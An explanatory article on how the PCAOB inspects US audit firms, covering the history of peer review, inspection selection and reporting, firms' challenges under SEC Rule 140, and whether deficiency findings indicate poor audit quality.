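# Boards That Inspect Auditors: What Their Findings Show and What They Miss

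## Why boards were set up to inspect auditors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish accounts every year and have an outside accounting firm examine them. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect these accounting firms. Its inspectors pick some of the audits a firm has finished, read the records, and report whether the auditors did enough work to justify the opinion they signed. Many other countries then set up boards of their own.

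### What an auditor signs

The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the U.S. law that created the PCAOB, defines an audit as an independent accounting firm's examination of a company's financial statements "for the purpose of expressing an opinion" on them. In the opinion, the auditor states whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects" under American accounting rules. For larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, meaning the company's own procedures for keeping its accounts accurate.

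Auditors check only some of the entries in a company's accounts. The *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), from the Center for Audit Quality, a policy body affiliated with the accountants' professional institute, describes this as examining evidence "on a test basis". Auditors might count some of the stock, ask some customers to confirm what they owe, and rework some of management's estimates. Their opinion therefore can't be a guarantee. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general duties, requires them to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to an investor, and reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence but not certainty.

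Auditors are hard to grade by outcomes because a careful audit can miss a well-hidden fraud, while a lazy audit of an honest company still ends in a correct opinion. Since the outcome is only weak evidence of how well the audit was done, one has to examine the work itself.

Inspectors look at the audit file, also known as the workpapers. It should show what the auditors tested, what evidence they got, what they concluded, who did each piece of work and when, and who reviewed it. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit should be able to follow all this from the file. Firms must keep the file for at least seven years.

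Companies pay for their own audits. They may also buy other services from the same firm, which is why a firm registering with the PCAOB must list what each client paid it for audits, other accounting work and everything else. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion but never see the audit file. An auditor can lose a client by pressing too hard. Skimping on the work saves money, and in most years no outsider will notice.

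### Checking the checker

Second-order review means checking a checker's work rather than rechecking the original. A PCAOB inspector chooses parts of an audit, reads the file on those parts and interviews the audit team, but doesn't recount the stock in the warehouse. The inspector has no contact with the company, except possibly a talk with the chair of its audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit). An inspector who finds a deficiency has therefore learned that the auditor lacked evidence for a number, but the number may still be right. The Center for Audit Quality emphasizes this point and, although it has an interest in doing so, is correct.

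An appeal is a different thing. Somebody who has lost complains, and a higher authority lets the decision stand or replaces it. Inspectors need no complaint, they choose the audits themselves, and they don't issue a new opinion on the company's accounts. (Appeals do exist in the American system, but they belong to the auditors. A firm facing punishment can go from a hearing officer to the board, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, the US markets regulator, and from there to the federal courts.)

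Audit firms also review themselves. A second partner or an independent reviewer must approve each audit report, and every firm must run internal inspections. Internal reviewers can stop a bad opinion before the firm issues it, but they depend on the same clients' fees as the colleagues they review. The PCAOB's inspectors therefore test each firm's quality control system as well as individual audits.

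### When auditors reviewed one another

For twenty-five years before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) existed, auditors in the United States ran their own system for reviewing audit firms. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies, traces the idea to the mid-1960s, when the SEC disciplined accounting firms after corporate collapses and some of the large firms began occasionally reviewing each other. Accounting frauds at Equity Funding and Penn Central then led to congressional inquiries, and in 1976 one subcommittee called for government inspection of auditors. The proposal did not win a majority, but fear of it led the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, to set up voluntary peer review in 1977. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) points to draft legislation from June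 1978 that would have imposed something close to today's PCAOB.

Too few firms volunteered for review. After another run of failures in the 1980s, the SEC threatened to set up its own inspection programme. The AICPA's members voted against compulsory review once, then accepted it in January 1988. From 1989, any firm with public company clients had to join the AICPA's SEC Practice Section and be reviewed every three years. A Public Oversight Board, whose members came from outside the profession, supervised the section. However, the AICPA funded the board, and withdrew the money when the two disagreed over the extent of the board's authority.

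The firm under review could choose its reviewer, and more than 90% of the time it chose another audit firm. The reviewers read manuals and checklists, interviewed staff, looked through workpapers, and gave the whole firm one of three grades: unmodified, modified or adverse. A modified grade required evidence that the firm had failed to follow auditing standards. If the reviewers saw only "more than a remote possibility" of failure, they noted a weakness and still gave an unmodified grade.

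Lennox and Pittman collected 1,982 of these reviews from 1997 to 2007 (the programme continued after 2002, mainly for the audits of private companies). Reviewers gave an unmodified grade in 1,918 of them, or 96.8 percent, and an adverse grade in ten. Most audit firms might really have been sound, so these figures prove less than critics thought. Firms' behaviour after a bad grade is more telling. Of 26 firms whose last review had been modified or adverse, 18 (69 percent) changed reviewers the next time, compared with 32 percent of the 881 firms with an unmodified grade. Twenty-six firms is a small group, and a further test gave only weak support for the idea that switching led to a better grade. Still, any reviewer who hoped for repeat business could see a reason to be lenient. Löhlein also cites a survey by Russell and Armitage in which almost half of the reviewed firms admitted to working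 on the chosen files before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to choose which audit was reviewed.

The Enron and WorldCom scandals followed between the autumn of 2001 and the spring of 2002. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, had audited both companies. In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche, another of the largest firms, gave Andersen a clean peer review. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents from the Enron audit.

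The usual diagnosis of Andersen weakens the defence that its peer reviewers only sampled files and might never have opened the one that mattered. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, from June 2026, Logothetis recalled reporting from the time that partners had strong financial incentives of their own, that local offices acted independently, and that even when people at the firm knew the right accounting answer, the system did not reliably make it prevail. That is a defect in the firm's quality control system, which peer reviewers were supposed to examine.

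### What Congress built instead

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002. It moved oversight of public company audits from the auditing profession to a nonprofit corporation that is formally not part of the government.

The rest of the system depends on registration. The U.S. Congress made it unlawful for an unregistered firm to audit an issuer (a company whose securities are publicly traded). To register, a firm must name its clients and their fees, describe its quality controls, and agree in advance to produce documents and testimony at the board's request. A firm that stops cooperating can lose its registration and therefore its right to audit issuers.

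The board also writes the standards that auditors follow, which the AICPA used to write. It adopted the AICPA's standards as a stopgap in 2003. It did not replace the ones that set out the auditor's basic duties until May 2024 (PCAOB, 2024).

The board inspects firms annually if they audit more than 100 issuers and at least every three years otherwise. If it finds violations, it can suspend or revoke a firm's registration, bar individuals, and impose fines. The statute itself caps fines for a firm at $2 million per violation, or $15 million if the conduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent. The fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so the board has no financial reason to fine more.

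Its budget comes from a compulsory fee. Issuers pay in proportion to their market value, so a company that makes up one percent of the total pays one percent of the issuers' share. Since a 2010 reform, broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, have also contributed, in proportion to their capital. Audited companies therefore still pay for inspections, as they pay for audits, but they can't choose their inspector, and neither they nor the AICPA can cut off its funding after an unwelcome report.

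Congress also restricted who could serve on the board. Only two of the five full-time members may be or have been certified public accountants, and if one of them is the chair, that person must have been out of practice for at least five years. No member may take money from an accounting firm other than a fixed pension. The cap on accountants stops them from outvoting the other members, and it also means that most of the people who approve findings about audits have never been certified public accountants.

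The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget and every rule, and can cancel, reduce or increase any penalty the board imposes. Congress had allowed the SEC to remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2010, and the SEC has recently replaced all but one of the members, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026).

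Under the Act, inspectors' criticism of a firm's quality control system stays secret if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction within twelve months.

### What clients learned from each system

The new arrangement made inspections more independent, but some critics thought it made them less expert. Peer reviewers were practising partners and managers with current knowledge of the work, whereas PCAOB inspectors had left their firms, though the board said they averaged twelve years in practice.

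Lennox and Pittman tested only whether companies learned anything they cared about from either system's reports. If directors believe a report reveals an audit firm's quality, the firm should gain clients in the twelve months after a good report and lose them after a bad one. The paper compared the peer reviews with the PCAOB's first 545 inspection reports, issued up to the end of 2007.

| Report | Number | Firm gained clients on balance | Firm lost clients on balance |
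|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, unmodified, no weaknesses | 1,018 | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Peer review, modified or adverse | 64 | 6.2% | 26.6% |
| PCAOB, no weaknesses | 248 | 21.4% | 10.9% |
| PCAOB, several weaknesses | 149 | 32.2% | 34.2% |

After peer reviews, clients moved as one would expect. After PCAOB reports the pattern was too faint to tell from chance. (Large firms both churn more clients and collect more listed weaknesses, because inspectors open more of their files, so the last row is partly a row about size.)

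Lennox and Pittman's explanation is that the public part of a PCAOB report left out the information clients had been using. It gave no overall grade, and it included quality control findings only if the firm had failed to fix them. In the peer reviews, those were the disclosures associated with losing clients, while weaknesses in particular audits, which the PCAOB did publish, had mattered little. They concluded that the public knew less about differences between audit firms after the reform than before it, and they attributed this to the report format Congress had required rather than to the board.

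This result needs caution because only ten of the 545 reports concerned the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), so it mostly applies to small firms. It also concerns what clients believed. Other evidence is not fully consistent with it. In a survey that Löhlein cites, almost two thirds of audit committees said they did not consider peer reviews when recommending an auditor. A working paper by Gunny and Zhang, which Lennox and Pittman discuss, found that the accounting violations in PCAOB reports were associated with lower-quality earnings figures at the firms' clients, while peer reviews showed no such link.

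Peer review was lenient and self-interested, but it still carried information. The PCAOB seems to have trusted the old reviews enough to inspect the worst-graded firms first. Of the previously peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12.2 percent had received a modified or adverse grade. That share fell to 2.9 percent for those inspected in 2005 and to zero after that.

In *How should the auditors be audited?*, a published discussion of the paper, DeFond (2010) answered that inspections can work even if the reports are useless to clients, because the board cares more about raising audit quality than about publicizing it. That seems right, but it calls for a harder test than counting clients. One has to find out which bad audits the inspectors catch, which they miss, and whether auditors do better work because they may be inspected. Since the board depends on the SEC for its members and its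 budget, one also has to ask what protects its findings from powerful people who want them softened.

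## How an inspection is carried out and reported

Inspectors can catch a bad audit only if they review it, and they review few. In 2024 they inspected 171 audit firms and read parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Fourteen of those firms each audited more than 100 issuers, so the board inspects them every year. They are the American members of six global networks (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) and eight firms outside those networks. Nearly all the others are on the three-year cycle. For example, the board inspected Mancera, an audit firm in Mexico City, in 2021 and 2024, and read parts of three audits each time, according to the PCAOB's *2024 Inspection MANCERA, S.C* (2025).

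Inspectors review more audits at large firms than at small ones, but only a small share of each large firm's total. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. According to the same report, 67 companies account for about 3 percent of the firm's issuer audits, so the 64 inspected audits must also be about 3 percent.

### Choosing the audits

The firm has no say in which audits the inspectors pick. They choose most audits by risk, meaning the chance that the company's accounts contain a material misstatement. They consider the company's industry, its size and whether it does much business in emerging markets. According to the Center for Audit Quality, they also consider the firm's earlier inspection results, the findings of its internal reviewers, and the inspection history of the partner in charge. For 2024 the inspectors gave extra weight to regional banks,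 companies making acquisitions, technology companies with complicated revenue, and holders of digital assets.

At the firms inspected every year, 74 to 78 percent of the audits reviewed in each year from 2022 to 2024 were chosen based on risk, and 16 to 21 percent were chosen at random. A "target team", a group of inspectors who follow one topic across several firms, reviewed the rest. In 2025 this team looked at, among other things, audit work that Deloitte had sent to offshore service centres.

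The board picks some audits at random so that firms can't predict where inspectors will look. Random picks also give a rough test of whether the risk-based method finds worse audits. In 2023, inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 40 percent of the risk-based picks and 39 percent of the random ones. For 2024, the staff expected the figures to be 37 percent and 19 percent. Two years are too few to say which result is normal.

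Inspectors usually review the most recent audit, and most inspections begin within seven months of the auditor's report. The audit file should be final by then. The board has cut the time auditors have to assemble the final file after releasing their report from 45 days to 14. The shorter limit applies to larger firms for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and to all other firms a year later. It allows inspections to start sooner, and the PCAOB staff also wanted to shorten the time in which somebody might improperly alter the file. Under peer review, last-minute work on the chosen files had been common.

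### From the file to the comment form

Inspectors review only parts of each audit, which they call focus areas. They favour areas that are complex, involve large amounts, or have caused auditors problems before. Revenue is the most common choice. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they inspected, they reviewed the work on revenue in 51, inventory in 22, and goodwill and other intangible assets in 15. They also choose a few less usual areas, such as debt and accrued expenses, to see how auditors handle routine work when they don't expect it to be inspected. They found deficiencies in 10 percent of these less usual areas in 2024, down from 15 percent in 2023.

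The inspectors use the workpapers and interviews to try to learn whether the team followed the standards, how it responded to possible errors it found in the accounts, and whether the firm was independent of the company. If they talk to the chair of the audit committee, they ask how often the auditor raised difficult matters and what the committee thought of the answers. The PCAOB heard from more than 250 chairs in 2025 (PCAOB, 2026).

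The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describe what happens when an inspector can't find a test that should be in the audit file. The inspector first raises the gap with the firm, which may produce more documents. If that doesn't settle the matter, the inspection team sends the firm a comment form describing the suspected deficiency, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in the inspection report.

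The firm can't make a finding go away by doing the missing work now. The question is what evidence the auditors had when they signed. They may go back, run the test and find that the company's number was right all along, and the board can still publish the deficiency. (They may also find that it was wrong, in which case they may have to tell the company's management and stop investors from relying on the old opinion.)

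An inspection finding does not establish that anybody broke the law. The PCAOB can't fine a firm based on an inspection report alone, but inspectors can refer a serious case to its enforcement division or to the SEC.

### What goes into the report

The board sorts what it found into four parts.

| Part | What it covers | Public? | Deloitte, 2025 inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm signed an opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence | Yes | 3 of 64 audits |
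| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | Yes | In one audit, the team did not ask the audit committee about fraud risks |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on independence | Yes | 10 instances, at eight companies, of services the audit committee had not approved in advance |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | Only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months | Not public |

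The headline numbers come from Part I.A. Part I.B lists lapses that still left the auditor with enough evidence for its opinion, and some are very small. In two Deloitte audits, for instance, the auditor's report omitted a statement that the accounts included their notes.

Part I.C combines what the inspectors found with what the firm itself reported. Deloitte told the inspectors about 110 possible breaches over twelve months. Thirty-four were investments in companies the firm audited, and 21 of those involved a member of an audit team. The firm reported that in every case the lead auditor, usually Deloitte itself, had concluded that it was still objective. A high count might mean that a firm is careless or that it monitors its staff closely, so the PCAOB warns readers against comparing counts between firms.

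In Part I.A, the board puts each audit into one of three classes. An audit is classed as "incorrect opinion" if, because of the inspection, the company had to restate its accounts or the auditor had to withdraw or revise its opinion on the company's internal controls. A restatement unrelated to the inspection does not put an audit in this class. The remaining audits are classed by whether they have multiple deficiencies or a single one.

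Mancera's 2024 report includes an audit in that class. After the inspectors questioned the work on a communications company's revenue, the company reexamined its controls and found additional material weaknesses, which are flaws serious enough to let a material misstatement through. The company corrected its report on its controls, and Mancera reissued its opinion. None of Deloitte's three audits ended this way.

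### One finding, step by step

The first of those three is about "Issuer A", a company in consumer staples, the sector that includes food and household goods. The focus area was revenue.

A company whose system holds the wrong prices will record the wrong revenue. Companies guard against this with controls, such as requiring a second employee to approve every change to the price list. Deloitte was giving an opinion on Issuer A's controls as well as its accounts, so the audit team had to identify the controls over prices and test whether they worked. The inspectors wrote that, for certain business units, the team did not identify or test any such controls.

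An auditor who has tested a company's controls and found them sound may check fewer individual sales. Deloitte had assumed it could rely on the controls to that extent when it set the size of some of its samples for one business unit. But it hadn't tested the controls over prices, so the inspectors concluded that the samples were too small.

The PCAOB cited its standards on auditing internal controls, responding to risks, and sampling. It classed the audit under "multiple deficiencies", although the small sample resulted from the missing test. Because one oversight can receive the same label as two unrelated failures, the label is a poor guide to how badly an audit went.

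The other two findings are similar. At "Issuer B", a materials company, the audit team had marked revenue as a fraud risk, but it relied on the company's own report of customer discounts without checking that the report was accurate. It also estimated how many customers would fail to pay, using assumptions that had no reasonable basis. At "Issuer C", a financial company, the date a contract took effect helped determine when the company recorded revenue. The team tested controls that used those dates, but it did not test any control over whether the dates were right. The board classed this as a single deficiency.

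In all three audits, the auditors relied on some company data that they had not checked. An inspector can spot such a gap from the file alone, but can't as easily tell whether it mattered. The published finding on Issuer A omits how many sales were in the sample, how much revenue was involved, and whether any price was wrong.

### Twelve months to fix quality control

If several audits go wrong in similar ways, the cause may lie in the firm's training, supervision or methods. Inspectors look for such patterns and also examine the firm directly. They interview its leaders, read samples of partners' personnel files, and may compare their view of an audit with that of the firm's internal reviewers. The PCAOB has been discussing a new method that would put this work at the centre of inspections. Criticisms go into Part II when the inspectors conclude that the quality control system does not give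 reasonable assurance that staff will follow the standards.

A firm has twelve months from the date of the report to fix these problems. The PCAOB encourages the firm to start discussing its planned changes with the inspection staff early in that period. If the firm has not satisfied the board by the end, the board publishes the criticism in what it calls an expanded report.

The PCAOB posts expanded reports several times a year. In 2026, it posted two on 12 January, one on 26 March and two on 1 September.

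Because publication is the penalty, the firm has a strong reason to fix problems, but investors wait a long time for information. Readers of a new inspection report can't tell whether Part II is empty. If no expanded report has appeared after a year, the firm may have had nothing to fix, or it may have fixed a serious problem. Readers can't guess from Part I either, because the board tells them not to infer a quality control criticism from any number of deficient audits.

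### Contesting a finding

A firm that disagrees with the inspectors has two chances to stop a finding before the public sees it. Both come after the comment forms. King & Spalding, a law firm that represents auditors in these disputes, advises them in its client alert *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) to object on the comment form too, so that their record is consistent.

Once the staff have drafted the report, the firm has 30 days to respond to the board in writing. It can argue that the inspectors got a fact wrong or read a standard too strictly, and the board can change any finding for any reason. The report becomes final when a majority of the board votes for it.

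After that the firm can ask the SEC for a review. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allowed this from the start, but the SEC adopted a formal procedure, Rule 140, only in August 2010, in its *Amendments to the Informal and Other Procedures, Rules of Organization* (2010). Compliance Week reported at the time that the SEC had authorized its chief accountant to carry out the reviews. The rule's text is in the SEC's *Subpart A — Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (Regulation P)*.

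Under Rule 140 a firm can ask for review of a finding that it contested in the draft and that the board kept, or of one that appeared only in the final report. It can also contest the board's decision that it has failed to fix a quality control problem. The steps are as follows:

- The firm has 30 days from receiving the final report, or the board's decision, to make its request. The board can't publish during this time unless the firm agrees.
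- The SEC has another 30 days to decide whether to take the case.
- If the SEC takes it, the board has 15 days to respond, and the SEC should finish within 75 days of accepting the case, though it can extend this for good cause.

Without an extension the whole process lasts at most 135 days. A request holds back only the disputed passages, and the board publishes the rest once the first 30 days are over, unless the SEC decides otherwise. (The Center for Audit Quality's 2021 guide gives the impression that the whole report waits for the SEC, which is not what the rule provides.)

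The SEC asks whether the board's conclusion was "arbitrary and capricious" or otherwise inconsistent with the purposes of the Act, and does not inspect the audit again. American courts use the same phrase when they review government agencies. It favours the original decision-maker, because a conclusion with a reasoned basis stands even if the reviewer would have reached a different one. Two SEC officials called the test a "high hurdle" in May 2026, according to King & Spalding. If a firm succeeds, the SEC can order the board to revise the passage or never to publish it.

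Outsiders rarely learn how a case ended, because the SEC's decision is not public by default and neither side can take it to court. They can see the redactions, though. King & Spalding found several reports from 2024 and 2025 with a note saying that a passage had been left out while the SEC considered the firm's request. The board later reissued at least two of them, on Fiondella, Milone & LaSaracina and on TAAD, with the passages restored. That could mean the firms lost, or that the SEC had the board rewrite the text first.

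Mancera's request, by contrast, seems to have succeeded. In the reissued report, the note replacing one passage no longer mentions a pending request and reads only "Redacted pursuant to 17 C.F.R. 202.140", the legal citation for Rule 140. King & Spalding also takes this to mean that Mancera won. If so, the win was small, because the report still lists eight other deficiencies in Mancera's testing of the company's revenue controls and still puts the audit in the "incorrect opinion" class.

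In another 2026 release, the PCAOB announced that it had updated a report because of an SEC determination under Rule 140, but did not say what the SEC had decided.

King & Spalding argues that there has never been a better time for audit firms to challenge findings, because the new leaders of the SEC and the PCAOB want gentler inspections. The law firm sells help with such challenges, and a few redacted reports, mostly on little-known firms, are weak evidence that challenges now succeed more often. It also suggests that audit firms ask the SEC to remove even the redaction notes, so that readers won't know there was a finding.

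### What stays confidential

The cover of each public report cites sections 104 and 105 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as the reason parts are missing. Section 104 (*15 USC 7214*) requires the board to publish its reports "in appropriate detail", but it also protects confidential and proprietary information and contains the twelve-month rule on quality control. Section 105 keeps confidential the documents that the board prepares or receives for an inspection, so investors see the board's description of a gap in the audit file but not the file itself.

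In its reports, the board replaces each company's name with a letter. It also gives the company's industry, unless that would identify the company. An investor in a food company can't tell from the Deloitte report whether that company is Issuer A.

Part of the firm's response is also kept from the public. The board attaches the response to the published report but removes comments on the non-public parts unless the firm wants them published. If the firm persuades the board to drop a point from the draft or correct a mistake, the board routinely agrees, on request, to keep the firm's comments on that point confidential. This protects firms from accusations the board no longer makes. But the published report then shows no sign of the objection, not even a redaction, so outsiders can't count how many findings were dropped from the draft. CLS Blue Sky Blog has asked whether the Big Four's 2025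 results are too good to be true, and the published reports don't show whether successful objections improved those results.

Investors also wait a long time for the information they do get. The Deloitte report is dated 21 May 2026, but the PCAOB released it on 13 August. Most of the audits it covers were of 2024 accounts. The previous year's reports on the six largest firms came out in March, five months earlier in the year.

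## What a deficiency finding says about an audit

A Part I.A finding, such as those in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection BDO USA, P.C* (2026), means that the auditors signed an opinion without "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support it. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. A large number of unchecked sales reports may be sufficient but not appropriate. The finding may concern the opinion on the accounts, the one on internal controls, or both.

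People easily confuse a deficiency finding with a misstatement in the company's accounts. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts are misstated, because they see only the audit file and whatever the company has published.

A restatement happens when a company corrects accounts it has already published. In the serious kind, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement, the company must disclose that investors can't rely on the old accounts. An error that nobody notices doesn't lead to a restatement.

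Fraud requires intent, and many misstatements are honest mistakes.

The PCAOB must bring a separate case to impose discipline, and it may do so if, for example, a firm fails to deal properly with a deficiency. The board finalized 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 33 of them about the performance of an audit, according to *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, a review of the year by the consultancy Cornerstone Research. In 73 percent of those 33, the board also alleged violations of its quality control standards, so the typical case went beyond a single badly done test.

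### Lucky audits and unlucky ones

Whether the auditor had enough evidence and whether the accounts were right are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

Dennis McGowan, a former auditor now at the Center for Audit Quality, describes an inspection he went through in *Audit Quality Is More Complex Than One Board's Inspection Data* (2023). The inspectors concluded that his team had not collected enough evidence. The team then gathered more and did not change its opinion. The company's figures held up, but the auditors had signed the opinion before they had enough evidence to know that.

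At BDO, by contrast, inspectors' questions about a healthcare company, "Issuer A", led the company to restate its accounts and BDO to change its opinion on the company's controls to an adverse one. The company planned to sell some business units and had recorded the loss it expected to make on them. For some of these units, it had valued certain assets at less than zero or recorded a loss larger than the value of everything it was selling. BDO had tested the company's controls over these calculations but missed the problem.

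It is harder to prove that an audit had adequate evidence and that the accounts were also correct. About the closest example in public documents is the PCAOB's (2026) report on its 2025 inspection of the audit firm EisnerAmper, which found no Part I.A deficiency. The table uses an invented case for a careful audit of false accounts, because inspection reports don't name the companies audited and outsiders therefore can't check whether the audit behind a later scandal had passed inspection.

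| | Accounts right | Accounts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence adequate | EisnerAmper's audits in the 2025 inspection, as far as anyone knows | Invented case: a customer helps the company fake a sale, and confirms it in writing when the auditor asks |
| Evidence inadequate | McGowan's audit | BDO's audit of Issuer A |

Inspectors try to tell the two rows apart. Investors who have lost money care about the columns.

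### The argument for discounting findings

The audit profession has a standard reply to bad inspection results. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Findings rarely lead to restatements.
2. Most findings must therefore concern documentation or debatable judgments, and not wrong numbers.
3. A finding therefore tells us little about the quality of an audit.

The Center for Audit Quality relies heavily on the rarity of restatements, and McGowan writes that a deficiency "isn't in itself an indication of low audit quality". Arguing from the first point to the second depends on a middle step that often goes unstated.

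In August 2026, the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reported that "only one of the 312 audits reviewed by the PCAOB" in 2025 had resulted in a restatement. Those 312 were audits by the six largest American firms, according to the center's newsletter, *Audit Insider* (2026), and not the board's total for the year. The board reviewed more than 880 audits in 2025, according to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026). Of these, 103 were audits of broker-dealers, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026), which leaves about 780 audits of public companies. The one-in-312 figure therefore covers about 40 percent of the public company audits reviewed and does not measure restatements among the rest, which other firms carried out.

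The argument also uses the wrong denominator. Most of the 312 inspected audits had no Part I.A finding, so there was no reason to expect their inspections to lead to restatements. The counts for each firm in Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* add up to 39 deficient audits. One restatement in 39 is still rare, but it is eight times as frequent as one in 312.

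Two longer series suggest the same thing. *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (Teitelbaum, 2024) gives the Center for Audit Quality's own count for firms that the board inspects every year. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from the data company Audit Analytics.

| Source and period | Audits inspected | Deficient audits | Restatements | Restatements per 100 deficient audits |
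|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Audit Quality and Accounting Today, 2025, six largest US firms | 312 | 39 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Teitelbaum, 2009–2022, US firms inspected annually | 4,668 | 1,451 | 37 ("Big R" only) | 2.5 |
| Doxey and colleagues, August 2004 to July 2021 | not given | 4,412 | 233 | 5.3 |

The last rate may be higher because it takes in smaller audit firms, or because it counts lesser restatements too.

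Counting restatements also misses some wrong audit opinions. In its 2023 to 2025 inspections of BDO, the board listed 53 deficient audits, and inspection overturned opinions in four of them. Two of the four led to restatements. In the other two, the accounts stood, but BDO had to change its opinion on the company's internal controls.

Still, findings rarely lead to restatements. Even the highest of these rates is about one in nineteen.

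### A restatement needs someone to look

Teitelbaum goes further and mistakenly writes that inspections have "confirmed" these firms' opinions 99 percent of the time since 2009. The inspections failed to overturn 99 percent of the opinions, which is much weaker than confirming them, because the inspectors usually had no way to find out whether the accounts were right.

After a deficiency finding, the firm that signed the opinion is mainly responsible for checking whether the financial statements contain a material error, and the PCAOB reviews only a sample of this follow-up work. Most auditors presumably do it properly. But a firm that finds a material error has to admit that its own opinion was wrong, so it has little reason to look hard.

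Inspectors could see the error at Issuer A from the audit file, because a company can't lose more on a group of assets than their carrying value. If the auditor never pulled a fake invoice recorded in the ledger, the file would contain no such evidence of it.

Many findings also concern estimates, and a bad estimate often doesn't lead to a restatement. In five of BDO's ten deficient audits in 2025, the auditors had not sufficiently tested an estimate. For example, a company that was too optimistic about a business it bought normally writes down the goodwill (the amount it paid beyond the value of the business's identifiable assets) in a later year. It restates its earlier accounts only if it made an error given what it could have known at the time. Investors can therefore lose money on an optimistic forecast that the auditor accepted without enough testing, even if the company never restates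 its accounts.

How many misstatements does nobody ever find? Doxey and colleagues collect several attempts to estimate this:

- Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, whose accounts came under unusual scrutiny after the firm collapsed. They estimated that 41 percent of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that 10 percent had been committing securities fraud.
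- Zakolyukina's model implied that between 2 and 22 percent of chief executives misstate earnings in a given year, though mostly by small amounts.
- Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg asked executives outright about financial statement fraud at their companies, and none admitted any. When they mixed the question into a list of harmless statements, which hid each person's answer, the estimate rose to 12.4 percent over five years. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 23.6 percent.

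Doxey and colleagues distrust these estimates because they differ so much and each needs strong assumptions. They also point out that auditors, directors, short sellers, lawyers and journalists all have reasons to expose false accounts. One study they cite covered 6,702 company-years in which the SEC had sent letters querying companies' filings, and only 211 restatements seemed to result. That is some evidence that the accounts were mostly sound, but an SEC letter asks the company to explain itself, so this check also relies heavily on the answers of the party under suspicion.

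The 41 percent figure comes from an unusual period and probably doesn't describe companies today. But even a low rate, such as 2 percent a year, would mean many more hidden misstatements than the handful of restatements that inspections cause.

### Are the findings just paperwork?

The Part I.A findings in the BDO report are about work that the inspectors thought the auditors should have done, which suggests that deficiency findings are mostly not about poor paperwork. When the firm left relevant workpapers out of one final audit file, the board put that in Part I.B, among the lesser breaches.

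At a communications company, "Issuer C", BDO tested revenue using data on customer activity from computer systems whose controls the company itself had declared ineffective, and it did not do enough to check that the data were accurate. "Issuer D" was a consumer company whose survival was in serious doubt, but BDO concluded that the managers' plan removed the doubt. The inspectors wrote that BDO had learned how the managers made the forecast that went with the plan but had not otherwise evaluated it. If Issuer D survives, its accounts may never need correcting, but its investors will still have relied on an assurance that BDO had done little to support.

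Other findings depend on judgment. In its audit of "Issuer F", BDO had to assess the company's forecasts of its spending. It questioned managers, examined part of one assumption and compared some assumptions with later forecasts. The inspectors thought this was too little, but a reasonable auditor could disagree. It can also be hard to tell missing evidence from missing documentation, because a team that ran a test but kept no record of it will struggle to prove that it did. Public reports don't show how many findings began that way.

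Teitelbaum proposes separating findings about audit procedures from findings that a company departed from accounting rules, and cites research suggesting that clients already do so. In one study, small audit firms whose findings concerned only procedures were no more likely to lose clients than firms with clean reports. In another, findings about procedures at the larger firms were associated with higher audit fees, while findings about accounting errors were associated with lower ones. Separate counts would be useful, but these studies measure how clients react, and a company's managers may not mind an auditor who asks too few questions, since investors bear the risk.

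### Judging auditors by results

Doxey and colleagues give a better version of the profession's argument because they define quality explicitly, as "the accuracy and reliability with which the audit identifies material misstatements". On this view, evidence, independence and good supervision matter only because they make opinions more accurate, and the sensible test is how often audited accounts turn out to be wrong. By this test, American audits are very good, because the rate of "Big R" restatements since 2007 has been low compared with 5 percent, a common rule of thumb for acceptable audit risk.

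Doxey and colleagues consider an objection to judging audits only by accuracy. Suppose one auditor signs without doing any work, another signs after a thorough audit, and both companies' accounts happen to be right. If only accuracy counts, the two audits are equally good, and the idle auditor was more efficient. Doxey and colleagues reply that the idle auditor bothers us because such a person would miss a misstatement if there were one, so our worry is still about accuracy, but over many audits instead of one.

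That reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal to the inspectors, who are trying to find auditors who would have missed a misstatement. It also requires a track record long enough to expose such auditors. If 5 percent of a firm's clients have misstated accounts, an auditor who signs everything unread still has a 60 percent chance of getting ten opinions in a row right.

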